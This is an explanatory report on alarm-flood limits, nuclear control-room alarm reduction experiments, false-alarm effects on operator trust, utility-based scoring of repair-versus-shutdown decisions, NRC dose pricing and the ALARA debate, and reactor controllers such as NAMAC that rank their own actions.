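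Refineries and chemical plants have numerical targets for alarm rates. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a British guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA's target for normal operation is an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes. According to Emerson, a maker of control systems, the maximum manageable long-term rate in these publications is 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, draws on both to define an alarm flood as a rate that an operator cannot manage effectively, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

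These numbers are based more on judgement than on experiments. Emerson writes that they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Reising and Montgomery (2005) compared the EEMUA target with alarm rates at 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, and concluded that it was achievable, although not every console met it. Their survey did not test whether operators perform worse when alarm rates exceed the target.

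Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes one experiment that varied the alarm rate. Students performed almost equally well at every rate from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, although EEMUA had called ten "very likely to be unacceptable". Their performance fell significantly at 20 alarms, and grouping the alarms by priority then improved it by about 40%. The lower targets could still be right for a working operator, who has other duties and must keep up the pace for a whole shift.

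After a shutdown, nuclear plants far exceed all of these figures. The 125 alarms in ten minutes, the interval EEMUA uses, are more than 12 times the threshold for a flood. Removing half would leave about 62 and removing three quarters about 31, both still floods. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that even companies working towards EEMUA 191 may have to cut their alarms tenfold, but struggle to do so without making operators less aware of the plant's condition. A nuclear control room therefore needs a display that operators can use during a flood as well as rules that make floods smaller.

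The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance is mostly about such displays. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines (NUREG-0700, Revision 3)* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) is the latest edition of the guidelines that NRC staff use to review control rooms. In an earlier edition, the NRC recommends no more than 50 alarms on one panel of tiles, the labelled windows that light up in a fixed position. It also recommends listing high-priority messages first and using pages instead of a scrolling list, which is hard to read as new alarms arrive.

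Several recommendations address problems from 1979. Operators should be able to silence the horn from any set of alarm controls in the main operating area, but acknowledge an alarm only from a place where they can read it. With separate controls, a crew can stop the noise without losing track of which alarms are new. If the system changes its own settings during a flood of alarms, for instance by silencing low-priority ones, it should alert the operators and keep displaying the current setting.

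The 1996 edition said designers should remove enough alarms for the crew to detect, understand and act on every important one in time. It gave no figure, and NUREG/CR-6691 concluded four years later that neither its own experiment nor earlier research could provide one.

### Earlier simulator tests

Before running its own experiments, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed earlier ones from the 1980s and early 1990s, which had given mixed results. In a 1982 test at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway, students looking at static screens diagnosed faults more accurately from a filtered list of alarms. But when Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews in 1985 on a simulation that changed over time, a filter that removed about half the alarms made little difference. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of later ones, and the filter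 did not solve that problem.

Two other studies found that such methods helped operators notice faults they might overlook while dealing with something else. Fujita had nine crews of three test a Japanese system that ranked alarms by their current importance. The crews did not identify the first fault faster, but they noticed a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. Fink and colleagues suppressed the alarms that normally follow a shutdown, and operators missed half as many unusual alarms as with an ordinary tile display. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helped the crew understand what was happening.

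These results are hard to combine because many of the studies compared entire alarm systems. In Baker's test, for example, the display and the filter changed together, so a good display could have made up for a bad filter or the reverse. NUREG/CR-6691 aimed to vary the two separately.

### The NUREG/CR-6691 experiment

Twelve operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland took part, in six crews of two. They had an average of about ten years of control-room experience. The tests took place in Halden's full simulator, which ran a model closely linked to the one in Loviisa's training simulator. Since the controls differed from those at Loviisa, the crews had eight hours of instruction and at least two days of practice before the tests.

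The researchers compared three displays. The first showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions across eight screens. The second, a mixed display, kept tiles for the important alarms and put the details in message lists. The third placed important alarms inside diagrams of the plant and also used message lists.

They also compared three levels of reduction. The baseline removed nothing. The middle level used delays and mode rules and separated out status messages, which cut the number of alarms by about half. The highest level also used the rules for paired setpoints and for causes and effects to drop redundant alarms, and cut the total by about three quarters. The removed alarms went either to a separate list or to a display that operators had to request. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight.

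| Design | Display | Alarms removed | Where the removed alarms went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tiles | None | Not applicable |
| 2 | Mixed | None | Not applicable |
| 3 | Mixed | About half | Separate list |
| 4 | Mixed | About half | Hidden until requested |
| 5 | Mixed | About three quarters | Separate list |
| 6 | Mixed | About three quarters | Hidden until requested |
| 7 | Tiles | About half | Hidden until requested |
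| 8 | Plant diagrams | About half | Hidden until requested |

Each crew used every design twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one, for a total of 96 runs of 30 to 45 minutes. The simple scenarios included a turbine shutdown and a failed valve coupling. The complex ones included a small leak of reactor coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and oil in the compressed-air system. The researchers varied the order between crews so that practice would not favour any one design.

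They measured performance in four ways:

- Plant condition: how far five important readings were from their values in an ideal run.
- Operators' actions: how many of the necessary detections and actions the crew completed, weighted by importance. An expert checked them off during the run.
- Awareness: answers to questions about the plant's past, present and future state. The simulator stopped three times in each scenario for these, with all the screens blank.
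- Workload: operators' ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors.

After their last run, the operators ranked the displays, the levels of reduction and the two ways of handling removed alarms.

### What the crews did and what they preferred

Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. Plant condition scores did not differ significantly in any comparison, so neither the displays nor the removal of alarms had a measurable effect on the simulated plant.

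The score for operators' actions did vary with the mixed display. Crews averaged about 76 when the system removed no alarms, 68 when it removed half, and 76 when it removed three quarters. If fewer alarms had made the work easier, the score should have improved with each reduction. With the tile display, removing alarms had no effect on this score.

The best display depended on how complex the scenario was. Crews averaged 88 with tiles and 75 with the mixed display in simple scenarios, but 70 with tiles and 73 with the mixed display in complex ones. Crews had better awareness early in a scenario, but worse awareness later, when alarms were hidden than when they were shown in a separate list. Workload ratings were slightly lower with hidden alarms when the system removed half of the alarms (37 against 39), but higher when it removed three quarters (41 against 37).

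Some of these differences probably arose by chance. The researchers ran many tests and counted a result as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, a looser standard than the usual 5%. If the designs had no effect, about one test in ten would still have counted as significant. The researchers acknowledged this risk and gave more weight to effects that appeared in several measures.

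The operators' preferences were much clearer. All 12 ranked having no alarm reduction last, and ten ranked the greatest reduction first. Ten also preferred hiding alarms to showing them in a separate list, which they thought could distract them or lead someone to read the wrong list. Eight chose the mixed display as best.

The operators performed as well in the condition they ranked last as in the one they ranked first. They also preferred hiding alarms, although this was associated with worse awareness late in a scenario. Their preferences are not necessarily mistaken, because an easier display may leave people less tired after a shift, which a 45-minute run would not reveal. Several operators said they mainly noticed the reduction in alarms after a disturbance was over, when few nuisance alarms remained.

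The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the small effects on performance to good designs and resourceful crews. All eight designs used colour to mark priority, and the simulator had overview screens, trend graphs and detailed diagrams. When the message lists filled up, many operators stopped reading them and used the tiles. One stopped using the alarm system altogether once he had worked out what was wrong. The researchers wanted part of the test repeated in a conventional control room, where operators have fewer other sources of information and might depend more on the alarms.

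This explanation is plausible, but the results also call for caution because a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected with only six crews. The researchers also excluded a display made up only of message lists, because earlier work had shown it to be unacceptable at these alarm rates. The results therefore compare only reasonable designs and do not show how much a plant with a bad alarm system would gain from a better one.

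In the 16 scenarios, the operators did not identify any important information that the rules had removed. This is encouraging, but 16 scenarios are a small test for rules that have to work in every emergency. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything that can go wrong, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with the rules removing something important in up to 17% of events.

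The operators were wary too. One said he wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was 100% correct. Others used routine alarms after a shutdown to confirm that each step had happened, and did not want the system to delete them. They also opposed letting individual operators choose the level of reduction, because a colleague who didn't know the setting could misread a display showing few alarms. The regulator used these findings to revise NUREG-0700.

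### How false alarms change people's responses

The crews at Halden knew that every scenario would contain a fault. In a real control room, serious faults are rare, and operators must decide whether to believe each alarm. NUREG/CR-6691 describes the alarm system and the operator as two detectors in series. If a more sensitive alarm system raises many more false alarms, operators may lose confidence in it and wait for more evidence before acting.

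A more sensitive alarm can therefore give a worse result overall. If an alarm detects 99% of faults, but its many false alarms have led operators to act on only 70% of its warnings, they will respond to about 69% of faults. If a less sensitive alarm detects 95% of faults and operators act on 90% of its warnings, they will respond to about 86%.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this "cry wolf" effect in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Students worked on another task while alarms sounded, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, and the rest responded to nearly all or nearly none. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are true will, on average, leave three quarters of the true ones unanswered. Agent C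 from the earlier example, with about 1 true alert in 100, would be far less reliable than any alarm system in this experiment.

Missed faults and false alarms affect trust differently. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, distinguished two kinds of trust, compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming that all is well when it doesn't). Thirty-two students performed a tracking task and monitored a system with an automated aid. An aid that missed faults mainly reduced their reliance, so they watched the instruments more closely. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than the aid that missed faults.

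Evidence from real work is less consistent. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

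The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger themselves, and the crews at Halden could check their other displays. The students had less information to judge by. False alarms may therefore do the most harm when people cannot quickly check them, as would happen with a monitoring agent that detects faults too subtle for operators to see on their own instruments.

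## Shut down or keep running: scoring safety, dose and cost after a component failure

Once operators confirm that an alert is real, managers have to decide what to do about the fault. Suppose a pump on the turbine side of a nuclear plant starts to leak. The pump is not safety-related, which means the plant doesn't rely on it to shut down the reactor or cool the fuel in an accident. Managers can send a crew to repair it while the reactor runs, reduce power first, or shut the reactor down.

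A repair at full power keeps the plant earning money but puts workers next to hot, running machinery. In a boiling-water reactor, where the steam that drives the turbine is slightly radioactive, it also gives them a higher radiation dose. A shutdown avoids most of the danger to workers but can cost millions of dollars. It also carries some risk, because it disturbs a steadily running plant and depends on other equipment working.

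*Risk-informed incident management for nuclear power plants*, Smith's 2002 doctoral thesis at MIT, develops a method for these choices and a prototype program that gives advice during an incident. The work was motivated partly by money and partly by the need for managers to be able to defend their decisions afterwards. The method combines two older tools: probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances that components fail, and a utility function, which scores options against several objectives.

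### From a failed part to the chance of an accident

In a probabilistic safety assessment, analysts list the disturbances that could start an accident and work out which further failures would let each one damage the reactor core. Suppose a disturbance that happens once in ten years damages the core only if two backup pumps both fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 demands. The chance of core damage is 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million a year. If one backup pump is already broken, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000 a year. If both backup pumps work but a pump on the turbine side is leaking, the disturbance might happen twice as often, which would raise the chance only to 1 in 5 million a year.

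Smith and Borgonovo (2012), in *Decision Making During Nuclear Power Plant Incidents*, explain how to use such a model to make a decision. The analyst divides the incident into periods during which the condition of the plant's equipment did not change, adjusts the model's inputs for each period, and recalculates the probability of core damage. If the model leaves out the failed part, the analyst adds it or uses a stand-in whose failure would have the same effect. The results provide probabilities for a decision tree, a diagram of each choice and the events that could follow it. The risk of an action can change within an hour because other equipment may fail or return to service.

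### Five objectives and one score

Managers care about more than the probability of core damage. In *An incident management system for nuclear power plants* (Smith, Apostolakis and Pagani, 2011), the decision maker chose five attributes, each corresponding to an objective: economics, radiological dose, industrial accidents, safety and stakeholder attention. Stakeholder attention covers reactions from outside the plant, such as press coverage or intervention by the regulator. No attribute measures the load on the operators' own attention.

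Each outcome gets a disutility on each of the five objectives, from 0 for the best level considered to 1 for the worst. An option's total is the weighted sum of these disutilities, averaged over the possible outcomes. The option with the lowest total is the recommendation, which therefore depends on how the weights are set.

Smith and colleagues started with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular interview technique. Apostolakis (2007) explains how it works in an MIT lecture, *DA 7. Decision Analysis in Practice*. The interviewer presents the objectives two at a time and asks how much more important one is than the other. An answer of 1 means equally important, 3 weakly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 absolutely. Five objectives make ten pairs. Four well-chosen pairs would be enough to set the objectives' weights, and the other six show whether the answers are consistent.

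They often don't. In the lecture's example, which applies the same scale to the levels of a single objective, "good" rates 3 against "moderate", "moderate" rates 3 against "bad", and "good" rates 6 against "bad". The first two answers imply that the third should be 9. To measure the disagreement, the analyst puts the answers in a table of n rows and n columns and calculates its largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals n if the answers agree perfectly. The consistency index is:

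CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

Here λ is about 3.018, so the index is 0.009. Apostolakis goes back to the person if the index is above 0.2, and the person always approves the final weights.

A limit of 0.2 allows large inconsistencies. If the third answer had been 2 instead of 6, the index would be only 0.13, although the other two answers imply 9. A low index also shows only that the answers agree with each other, so someone can be perfectly consistent and still give weights whose consequences they would reject.

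### How one weight can change the decision

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any plant. The first column gives the worst level considered for each objective. Disutility rises in proportion to the level and reaches 1 at the worst. A person-rem, a unit of collective dose, is one rem received by one person or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people.

| Objective and worst level | Weight | Repair while running | Reduce power | Shut down |
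|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics: $4 million lost | 0.50 | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Dose: 10 person-rem | 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Industrial accidents: 10 in 10,000 chance of a death | 0.10 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Safety: 10 in a million chance of core damage | 0.20 | 4 in a million | 3 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Stakeholder attention: 10 on a scale of 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
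| **Total disutility** | | **0.29** | **0.32** | **0.54** |

Repairing the pump while the reactor runs has the lowest total. If the manager doubles the weight on dose to 0.20 and shrinks the other four in proportion, so that the weights still add up to 1, the totals become 0.35 for the repair at power, 0.33 for reducing power and 0.49 for a shutdown. The plant should then reduce power. Reducing power overtakes the repair at a dose weight of about 0.16, and a shutdown would be best only if the dose weight were above 0.48.

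Differences of this size between people are normal. In the lecture's main example, six stakeholders judged the same six options for cleaning up a contaminated waste site. One option came first for four of them. The other two preferred a different option, which came fifth for one of the four.

The weights also imply prices that aren't visible in an interview. In the table, a loss of $4 million has a weight of 0.50 and 10 person-rem has a weight of 0.10, so 10 person-rem is as bad as losing $0.8 million. The manager who gave these weights is therefore willing to pay $80,000 to avoid one person-rem. If the worst dose considered had been 100 person-rem, the same weight of 0.10 would have implied $8,000. A manager can't say definitely whether dose matters more than cost without knowing how much of each is at stake. This is one reason Apostolakis advises setting the ranges for the specific decision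 rather than for decisions in general.

### Repairing inconsistent weights

Smith and colleagues ran into several problems of this kind and used two repairs, which in turn exposed shortcomings in the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

One repair was to check several objectives at once for indifference. If two outcomes contribute the same amount to the total, the decision maker should not mind which of them happens. In the illustrative table, all of these contribute 0.10:

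- a loss of $0.8 million
- a dose of 10 person-rem
- a 1 in 1,000 chance of a worker's death
- a 5 in a million chance of core damage
- the worst possible stakeholder attention.

Most managers would probably object to something on this list, and the analyst can see from the objection which weight to change. These questions are easier to answer than abstract ones about importance because they describe things that could happen at the plant.

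The other repair, which Smith and colleagues call "measurable equivalence", uses known facts to set the ratio between weights. Their example is the radiation dose that causes a death. Radiation and industrial accidents can both kill, so a plant that treats all deaths alike can use that dose to calculate the ratio between their weights without asking anybody.

In the illustrative table, dose should weigh 5.8 times as much as industrial accidents, but the manager gave them equal weights. The NRC's cost-benefit figures imply about one cancer death for every 1,700 person-rem. The worst dose considered, 10 person-rem, therefore amounts to about 0.0058 expected deaths, compared with 0.001 for the worst industrial risk.

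The manager can restore the ratio by raising the weight on dose, which makes reducing power the best option, or by lowering the weight on accidents, which keeps the repair at power best. The results differ because the ratio sets only how the two kinds of death compare with each other, not how either compares with money.

*Consistency checks in decision analysis*, Outten's 2004 MIT thesis with a case study of a nuclear plant, fills this gap by calculating the "value of a life" that a set of weights implies. The weights in the table imply a value of $800 million for a death from an industrial accident and about $140 million for a death from radiation. If both values are set to $9 million, a figure the NRC has used, the weights on dose and accidents each fall below 1% and the repair at power scores best by a wide margin.

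The weight on economics would then be about 440 times the weight on accidents, but the interview scale stops at 9. A scale this short cannot express the right ratio when one objective ranges over millions of dollars and another over very small chances of a death. This may well be one of the shortcomings that Smith and colleagues found, and it matters most for rare disasters.

### When disutilities should not be added

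Adding the five disutilities assumes additive independence. Apostolakis explains this as meaning that the level of one objective should not matter when someone assesses the utility of another. A pair of gambles can test this assumption. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the plant gets both a high dose and hostile press coverage, or neither. In the second, the coin decides which of the two it gets. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of the dose and a 50% chance of the coverage, so both get the same additive score.

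A manager may reasonably disagree. If plant staff can calmly explain a high dose on a quiet day, but a high dose during a press scandal would lose the plant public trust for years, the first gamble is worse. The independence assumption then fails, and the utility function needs an extra term for a high dose and a scandal happening together.

This assumption is about what people prefer, and it can hold even when events are linked. An accident at the plant would raise cost, dose and press attention together, but that alone doesn't invalidate the method, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its parts are linked. Links between events belong in the probability model.

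The five attributes could also overlap, which would lead to double counting. Apostolakis recommends scoring only fundamental objectives, which people care about in themselves, and leaving out means objectives, which matter only because of what they lead to. He gives core damage as an example of a means objective. If managers dislike the regulator's attention mainly because inspections cost money, then avoiding that attention is also a means objective, and the score counts the money twice if they have already included it under economics.

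Apostolakis still defends the additive score as a first approximation, because it represents preferences reasonably well when there is little uncertainty and because people in his process discuss the results before they decide. He also removes unacceptable options before scoring, so a large saving cannot compensate for an intolerable risk. Some people object to averaging consequences when the worst ones are huge and poorly understood. The NRC's *Formal Methods of Decision Analysis Applied to Prioritization of Research* (2003) describes this as a distinct philosophical position, which a more cautious utility function can only partly reproduce.

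### What decided the case studies

In another 2004 MIT thesis, *MIDAS*, Horng turned the method into software for minor incidents, including failures of components that are not safety-related. The program scores each option and tests how much the score depends on uncertain inputs. In two case studies, the best option usually depended more on cost and external attention than on risk.

This result is to be expected in a minor incident. In the table, a shutdown costs $2.8 million more than a repair at power and lowers the chance of core damage by 2 in a million. Even if core damage cost $10 billion, several times the estimate for Three Mile Island, that reduction would be worth only $20,000. A heavy weight on safety would change this result only if it put a far higher price on an accident.

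However, this conclusion depends on the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. At Three Mile Island, a leaking valve seemed a minor fault for months. Its main effect was that operators got used to a hot pipe, which no component failure rate would have captured. If a model omits such effects, the true reduction in risk could be many times larger than 2 in a million.

Horng adds that each option's safety is still reflected in its cost and in the attention it attracts. That is reassuring if regulators and journalists react to real danger, but if they react mainly to what they can see, giving their attention a large weight can favor a less visible option over a safer one. The method can't distinguish the two cases, because a manager who fears a deserved inspection would give the same interview answers as one who fears an undeserved scandal.

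A plant could check its weights against past decisions. Smith and Borgonovo designed their procedure for this purpose and demonstrated it on a 1985 loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The analyst reconstructs what the crew could have done at each point and calculates which action would have been best under a chosen utility function, such as the regulator's. If the crew acted differently, the analyst looks for the reason. The crew may have judged the probabilities differently, lacked information or had other priorities, and only a difference in priorities is a disagreement about weights.

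Scoring is also limited to the options someone has listed. The NRC's 2003 report makes this point about decision analysis in general and suggests that thinking carefully about objectives helps people invent better options. In the pump example, a temporary radiation shield might avoid most of the dose and could cost far less than reducing power.

### A price set by the regulator

The NRC also needs a dollar value for radiation dose when it compares the costs and benefits of a proposed requirement. It calculates this value instead of interviewing plant managers. It multiplies the risk of harm from one person-rem by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount society is assumed to pay to prevent one death among many people who each face a small risk.

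Before 1995, the NRC used $1,000 per person-rem, which it treated as covering all consequences outside a plant, including property damage. The 1995 figure covered only health. The NRC multiplied $3 million per life by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000, which gives $2,190, and rounded this to $2,000. The latest revision of the policy, NUREG-1530 (NRC, 2022), set the figure at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, based on $9.0 million per life, and included a method for keeping it up to date. These values imply a risk of about 5.8 in 10,000, so the figure rose even though the estimated risk per person-rem fell by about a fifth.

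At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, the 4 person-rem saved by reducing power in the illustrative example are worth $20,800, while the lost income is $800,000. The interview weights implied a value of $80,000 per person-rem, about 15 times the NRC's. To match the NRC, the manager would have had to give dose a weight of about 0.7% instead of 10%, and few people could distinguish such weights by intuition.

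The published price has clear advantages over interview weights. Anyone can see how the NRC obtained it and can challenge the value placed on a life separately from the cancer risk. Two plants facing the same choice will also treat a worker's dose alike. Interview weights can differ because one manager worries more about publicity than another, and someone who wants a particular answer can adjust them to get it.

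On the other hand, the price covers only one of the five objectives. Regulators don't publish a price for bad publicity, so a plant that cares about publicity still has to interview its managers. The price is also the same whether one worker receives a whole person-rem or a hundred workers share it, which some workers might dispute. Plant managers answer the interviews and a government agency chooses the price, so neither method directly reflects the preferences of the repair crew, who receive the dose.

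Outten proposed bringing the two approaches closer together by applying consistency checks to the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for grading plant performance. Its grades also depend on judgements about how much one kind of failing matters compared with another.

### Gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained what that means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the employer may have to pay for a measure even when its cost exceeds its benefit.

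For example, suppose a $50,000 shield would save 4 person-rem during the pump repair. At the NRC's price the benefit is $20,800, so the shield fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the plant would have to buy the shield, because it costs less than $62,400. The plant would not have to reduce power, which costs 38 times the value of the dose it saves.

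The argument for weighting the test toward safety is that the employer creates the risk and usually knows more about it, while the worker bears it. Risk estimates are also uncertain, and a margin protects workers if the true risk is higher. The argument against is that money spent at three times the value of a life could save more lives elsewhere. The test also leaves room for dispute because the judgment did not define "gross" with a number.

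### The US debate over "as low as reasonably achievable"

US radiation rules have long set dose limits and required plants that meet them to reduce doses further where reasonable, a duty known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains that this duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. If that is right, avoiding 4 person-rem below the limit prevents as much expected harm as avoiding 4 person-rem above it.

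On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the order also directed the agency to consider "determinate radiation limits". The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and some run by contractors, then removed ALARA from its regulations. AIP reported mixed reactions from Congress and nuclear experts.

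The NRC (2026) proposed its own changes on 1 July and published them on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls them potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The proposal would remove ALARA but keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would also keep the linear no-threshold model in a narrower role and simplify the process for planned exposures of workers. The public had until 31 August to comment, and AIP reported that the agency expected to issue final rules in November.

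NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the proposal in a statement quoted by the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, saying the limits would stay the same and the agency would eliminate "unnecessary ambiguity". His argument has some merit, because "reasonably" has no numerical definition and a cautious plant can spend far more on reducing a small dose than the NRC's own price would justify. In the pump example, even an afternoon of extra planning for a dozen engineers could cost more than one person-rem is worth at that price.

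The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC has confirmed the science behind the linear no-threshold model while dropping the principle based on it. This objection is hard to answer on scientific grounds, because an agency that accepts the model can't consistently argue that small doses do no harm. It has to argue that reducing them costs too much or that the duty to reduce them is too vague. A published price per person-rem would deal with both problems without giving up the duty.

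A decision tool that uses only fixed limits treats dose as a constraint, so it does not distinguish between doses below the limit. Suppose ten workers equally share the 8 person-rem from repairing the pump at full power. Each receives 0.8 rem, and reducing power would halve that. Both doses are well below the US limit of 5 rem a year for workers, so the tool would treat the two repairs as equally good for the crew.

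The American Nuclear Society notes that existing plants could keep their current programmes, so little may change at first. A plant could still give dose a weight or a price so that its software favours the lower dose, but doing so would be voluntary. That choice becomes more pressing when a reactor's control system applies the utilities itself, without a manager reviewing each recommendation.

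## Reactor controllers that rank their own actions

Managers may have hours or days to decide what to do about a leaking pump on the turbine side of a plant, but the fuel can overheat within a minute if a pump that cools the reactor slows down. Several research groups have therefore written programs that list the possible responses, predict what each would do to the reactor and choose the one with the best score. Their designers have to choose the objectives, and any rates for trading one off against another, before the fault happens.

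One of these programs is the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC). In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) describe it as recommending an action and leaving the decision to the operator. They also suggest that such a system might eventually replace the usual procedures at very small, remotely operated reactors.

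### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Lin and colleagues built NAMAC for a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a US reactor in which two pumps drove liquid sodium past the fuel. NAMAC works in four steps:

- Diagnosis: no sensor measures the temperature at the centre of the fuel, so a neural network estimates it from the temperature of the sodium at three places.
- Listing the options: if one pump slows down, the other can speed up. NAMAC considers a grid of speeds for the second pump, combined with different fuel temperatures at which it should start to accelerate.
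- Prediction: a second neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each option would lead to over about 200 seconds.
- Ranking: NAMAC subtracts this predicted peak from a safety limit of 685°C. The difference is the option's safety margin, and the option with the largest margin comes first.

If no option keeps the fuel below the limit, NAMAC recommends a scram, which is an immediate shutdown of the reactor.

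After the operator acts, NAMAC runs another check by continuing to estimate the fuel temperature and comparing each estimate with the earlier prediction. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it alerts the operator and recommends a scram, since either the plant or the model is not behaving as expected.

The set amount is another alert threshold, and setting it too low causes needless shutdowns. The check also relies on the same diagnosis network as the original recommendation. If that network's estimates are always 10°C too low, the prediction and the later estimate could match and both be wrong.

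### A failing pump

In the main demonstration, the first pump slowed to half its normal speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds after it began to slow, NAMAC recommended increasing the second pump's speed to 150% of normal, the maximum, without delay.

| | Highest fuel temperature | Compared with the 685°C limit |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 698.8°C | 13.8°C above |
| NAMAC's prediction for its recommendation | 664.1°C | 20.9°C below |
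| Simulated result of the recommendation | 655.5°C | 29.5°C below |

The recommended action kept the fuel below the limit, and the prediction was wrong in the cautious direction, but the test conditions were easy. The networks were trained on 1,024 simulated responses to this same slowdown, and the same simulator ran the test. The sensors had no errors, and the simulator paused while NAMAC calculated. Even so, the estimate of the current fuel temperature was wrong by up to 13°C, more than half of the predicted margin. The acceptance rule allowed errors of 5%, or about 30°C, which is more than the entire margin.

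They also tested NAMAC on other pump slowdowns. When the pump slowed at the same rate but ended at a different speed, NAMAC always predicted correctly whether the fuel would stay below the limit. When the pump slowed more gradually, a few predictions were too pessimistic. When it slowed faster than in the training data, NAMAC predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of the unsafe cases.

The researchers had switched off the later check for these tests. They expect that it would detect such errors and recommend a scram, but the operator would already have spent time on an inadequate action during the accidents that leave the least time to respond.

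### What a safety-only ranking leaves out

NAMAC's design lets users express preferences about safety, operability and performance, but the demonstration ranked actions by safety margin alone. The ranking did not account for wear on the second pump, so it gave no preference to a lower speed that would also have kept the fuel below the limit. Lin and colleagues left pump reliability and lifetime for later work. Both affect safety as well as cost, because a reactor with one failing pump depends heavily on the other.

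The safety limit affects only which options are acceptable, and therefore whether NAMAC recommends a scram. Lowering it from 685°C to 680°C would reduce every option's margin by 5°C, so the order of the options would stay the same.

The demonstration also favoured keeping the reactor running, although the score does not include money. A scram would probably cool the fuel more than any pump speed could, but NAMAC does not rank it against the other options. It would recommend a pump speed with a margin of 1°C rather than a shutdown. In effect, staying below the limit comes first, staying in operation second and extra margin third. That order may be sensible given the cost of a shutdown, but it results from how the designers drew up the list of options, so a user who looked only at the scoring rule would not find it.

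In 2016, Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a supervisory controller that uses a different kind of score, for plants with several small reactors. According to Lin and colleagues, it finds its options with fault trees and event trees, the diagrams that analysts use in probabilistic safety assessment, then scores them with utility functions for key reactor measurements. Its designers based these functions on the plant's safety and operating limits.

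A utility function can score all margins above a sufficient level equally, whereas a ranking by margin always favors the larger one. In the hypothetical example below, the temperature utility is 1 up to 665°C and then falls steadily to 0 at 685°C. A second utility covers pump wear, and the two have equal weight.

| Speed of second pump | Highest fuel temperature | Temperature utility | Wear utility | Average |
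|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 655°C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 130% | 662°C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 120% | 675°C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Ranked by margin, 150% comes first, while ranked by average utility, 130% does. The 130% option is easier on the pump, but ranking it first means treating 655°C and 662°C as equally safe, which is hard to justify if the estimated temperature can be wrong by 13°C. The designers would have to allow for the model's errors when setting the point at which utility starts to fall, and they would still need weights from interviews or published prices.

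### Trading power against pump wear

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer controller that makes such trades over months. A digital twin is a computer model that continually adjusts to match measurements from a real plant. The plant here is a 280-megawatt reactor with solid fuel pebbles and molten-salt coolant. Nobody has built this exact reactor, so a detailed physics simulation took its place.

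The controller has three goals: to meet grid demand, to reduce operation and maintenance costs, and to keep the plant within a safety envelope. It divides these goals between two programs.

The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to make the decisions that earn the most reward. Once a month it sets a target power for each hour of the coming month and decides whether to shut the plant down for work on its two main pumps. The agent is rewarded for closely matching the power the grid requests and for limiting pump wear and maintenance. These aims conflict because the pumps wear faster while the power is changing, so the agent can deliver less power than requested to reduce wear on a pump.

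The researchers took the agent's method from earlier work by Pylorof and Garcia (2022). To give the agent enough practice, they reduced their plant model to a version that simulates 60 months of operation in about one second of computing time. This version also scores each change in power, with lower scores for large steps that stress the plant.

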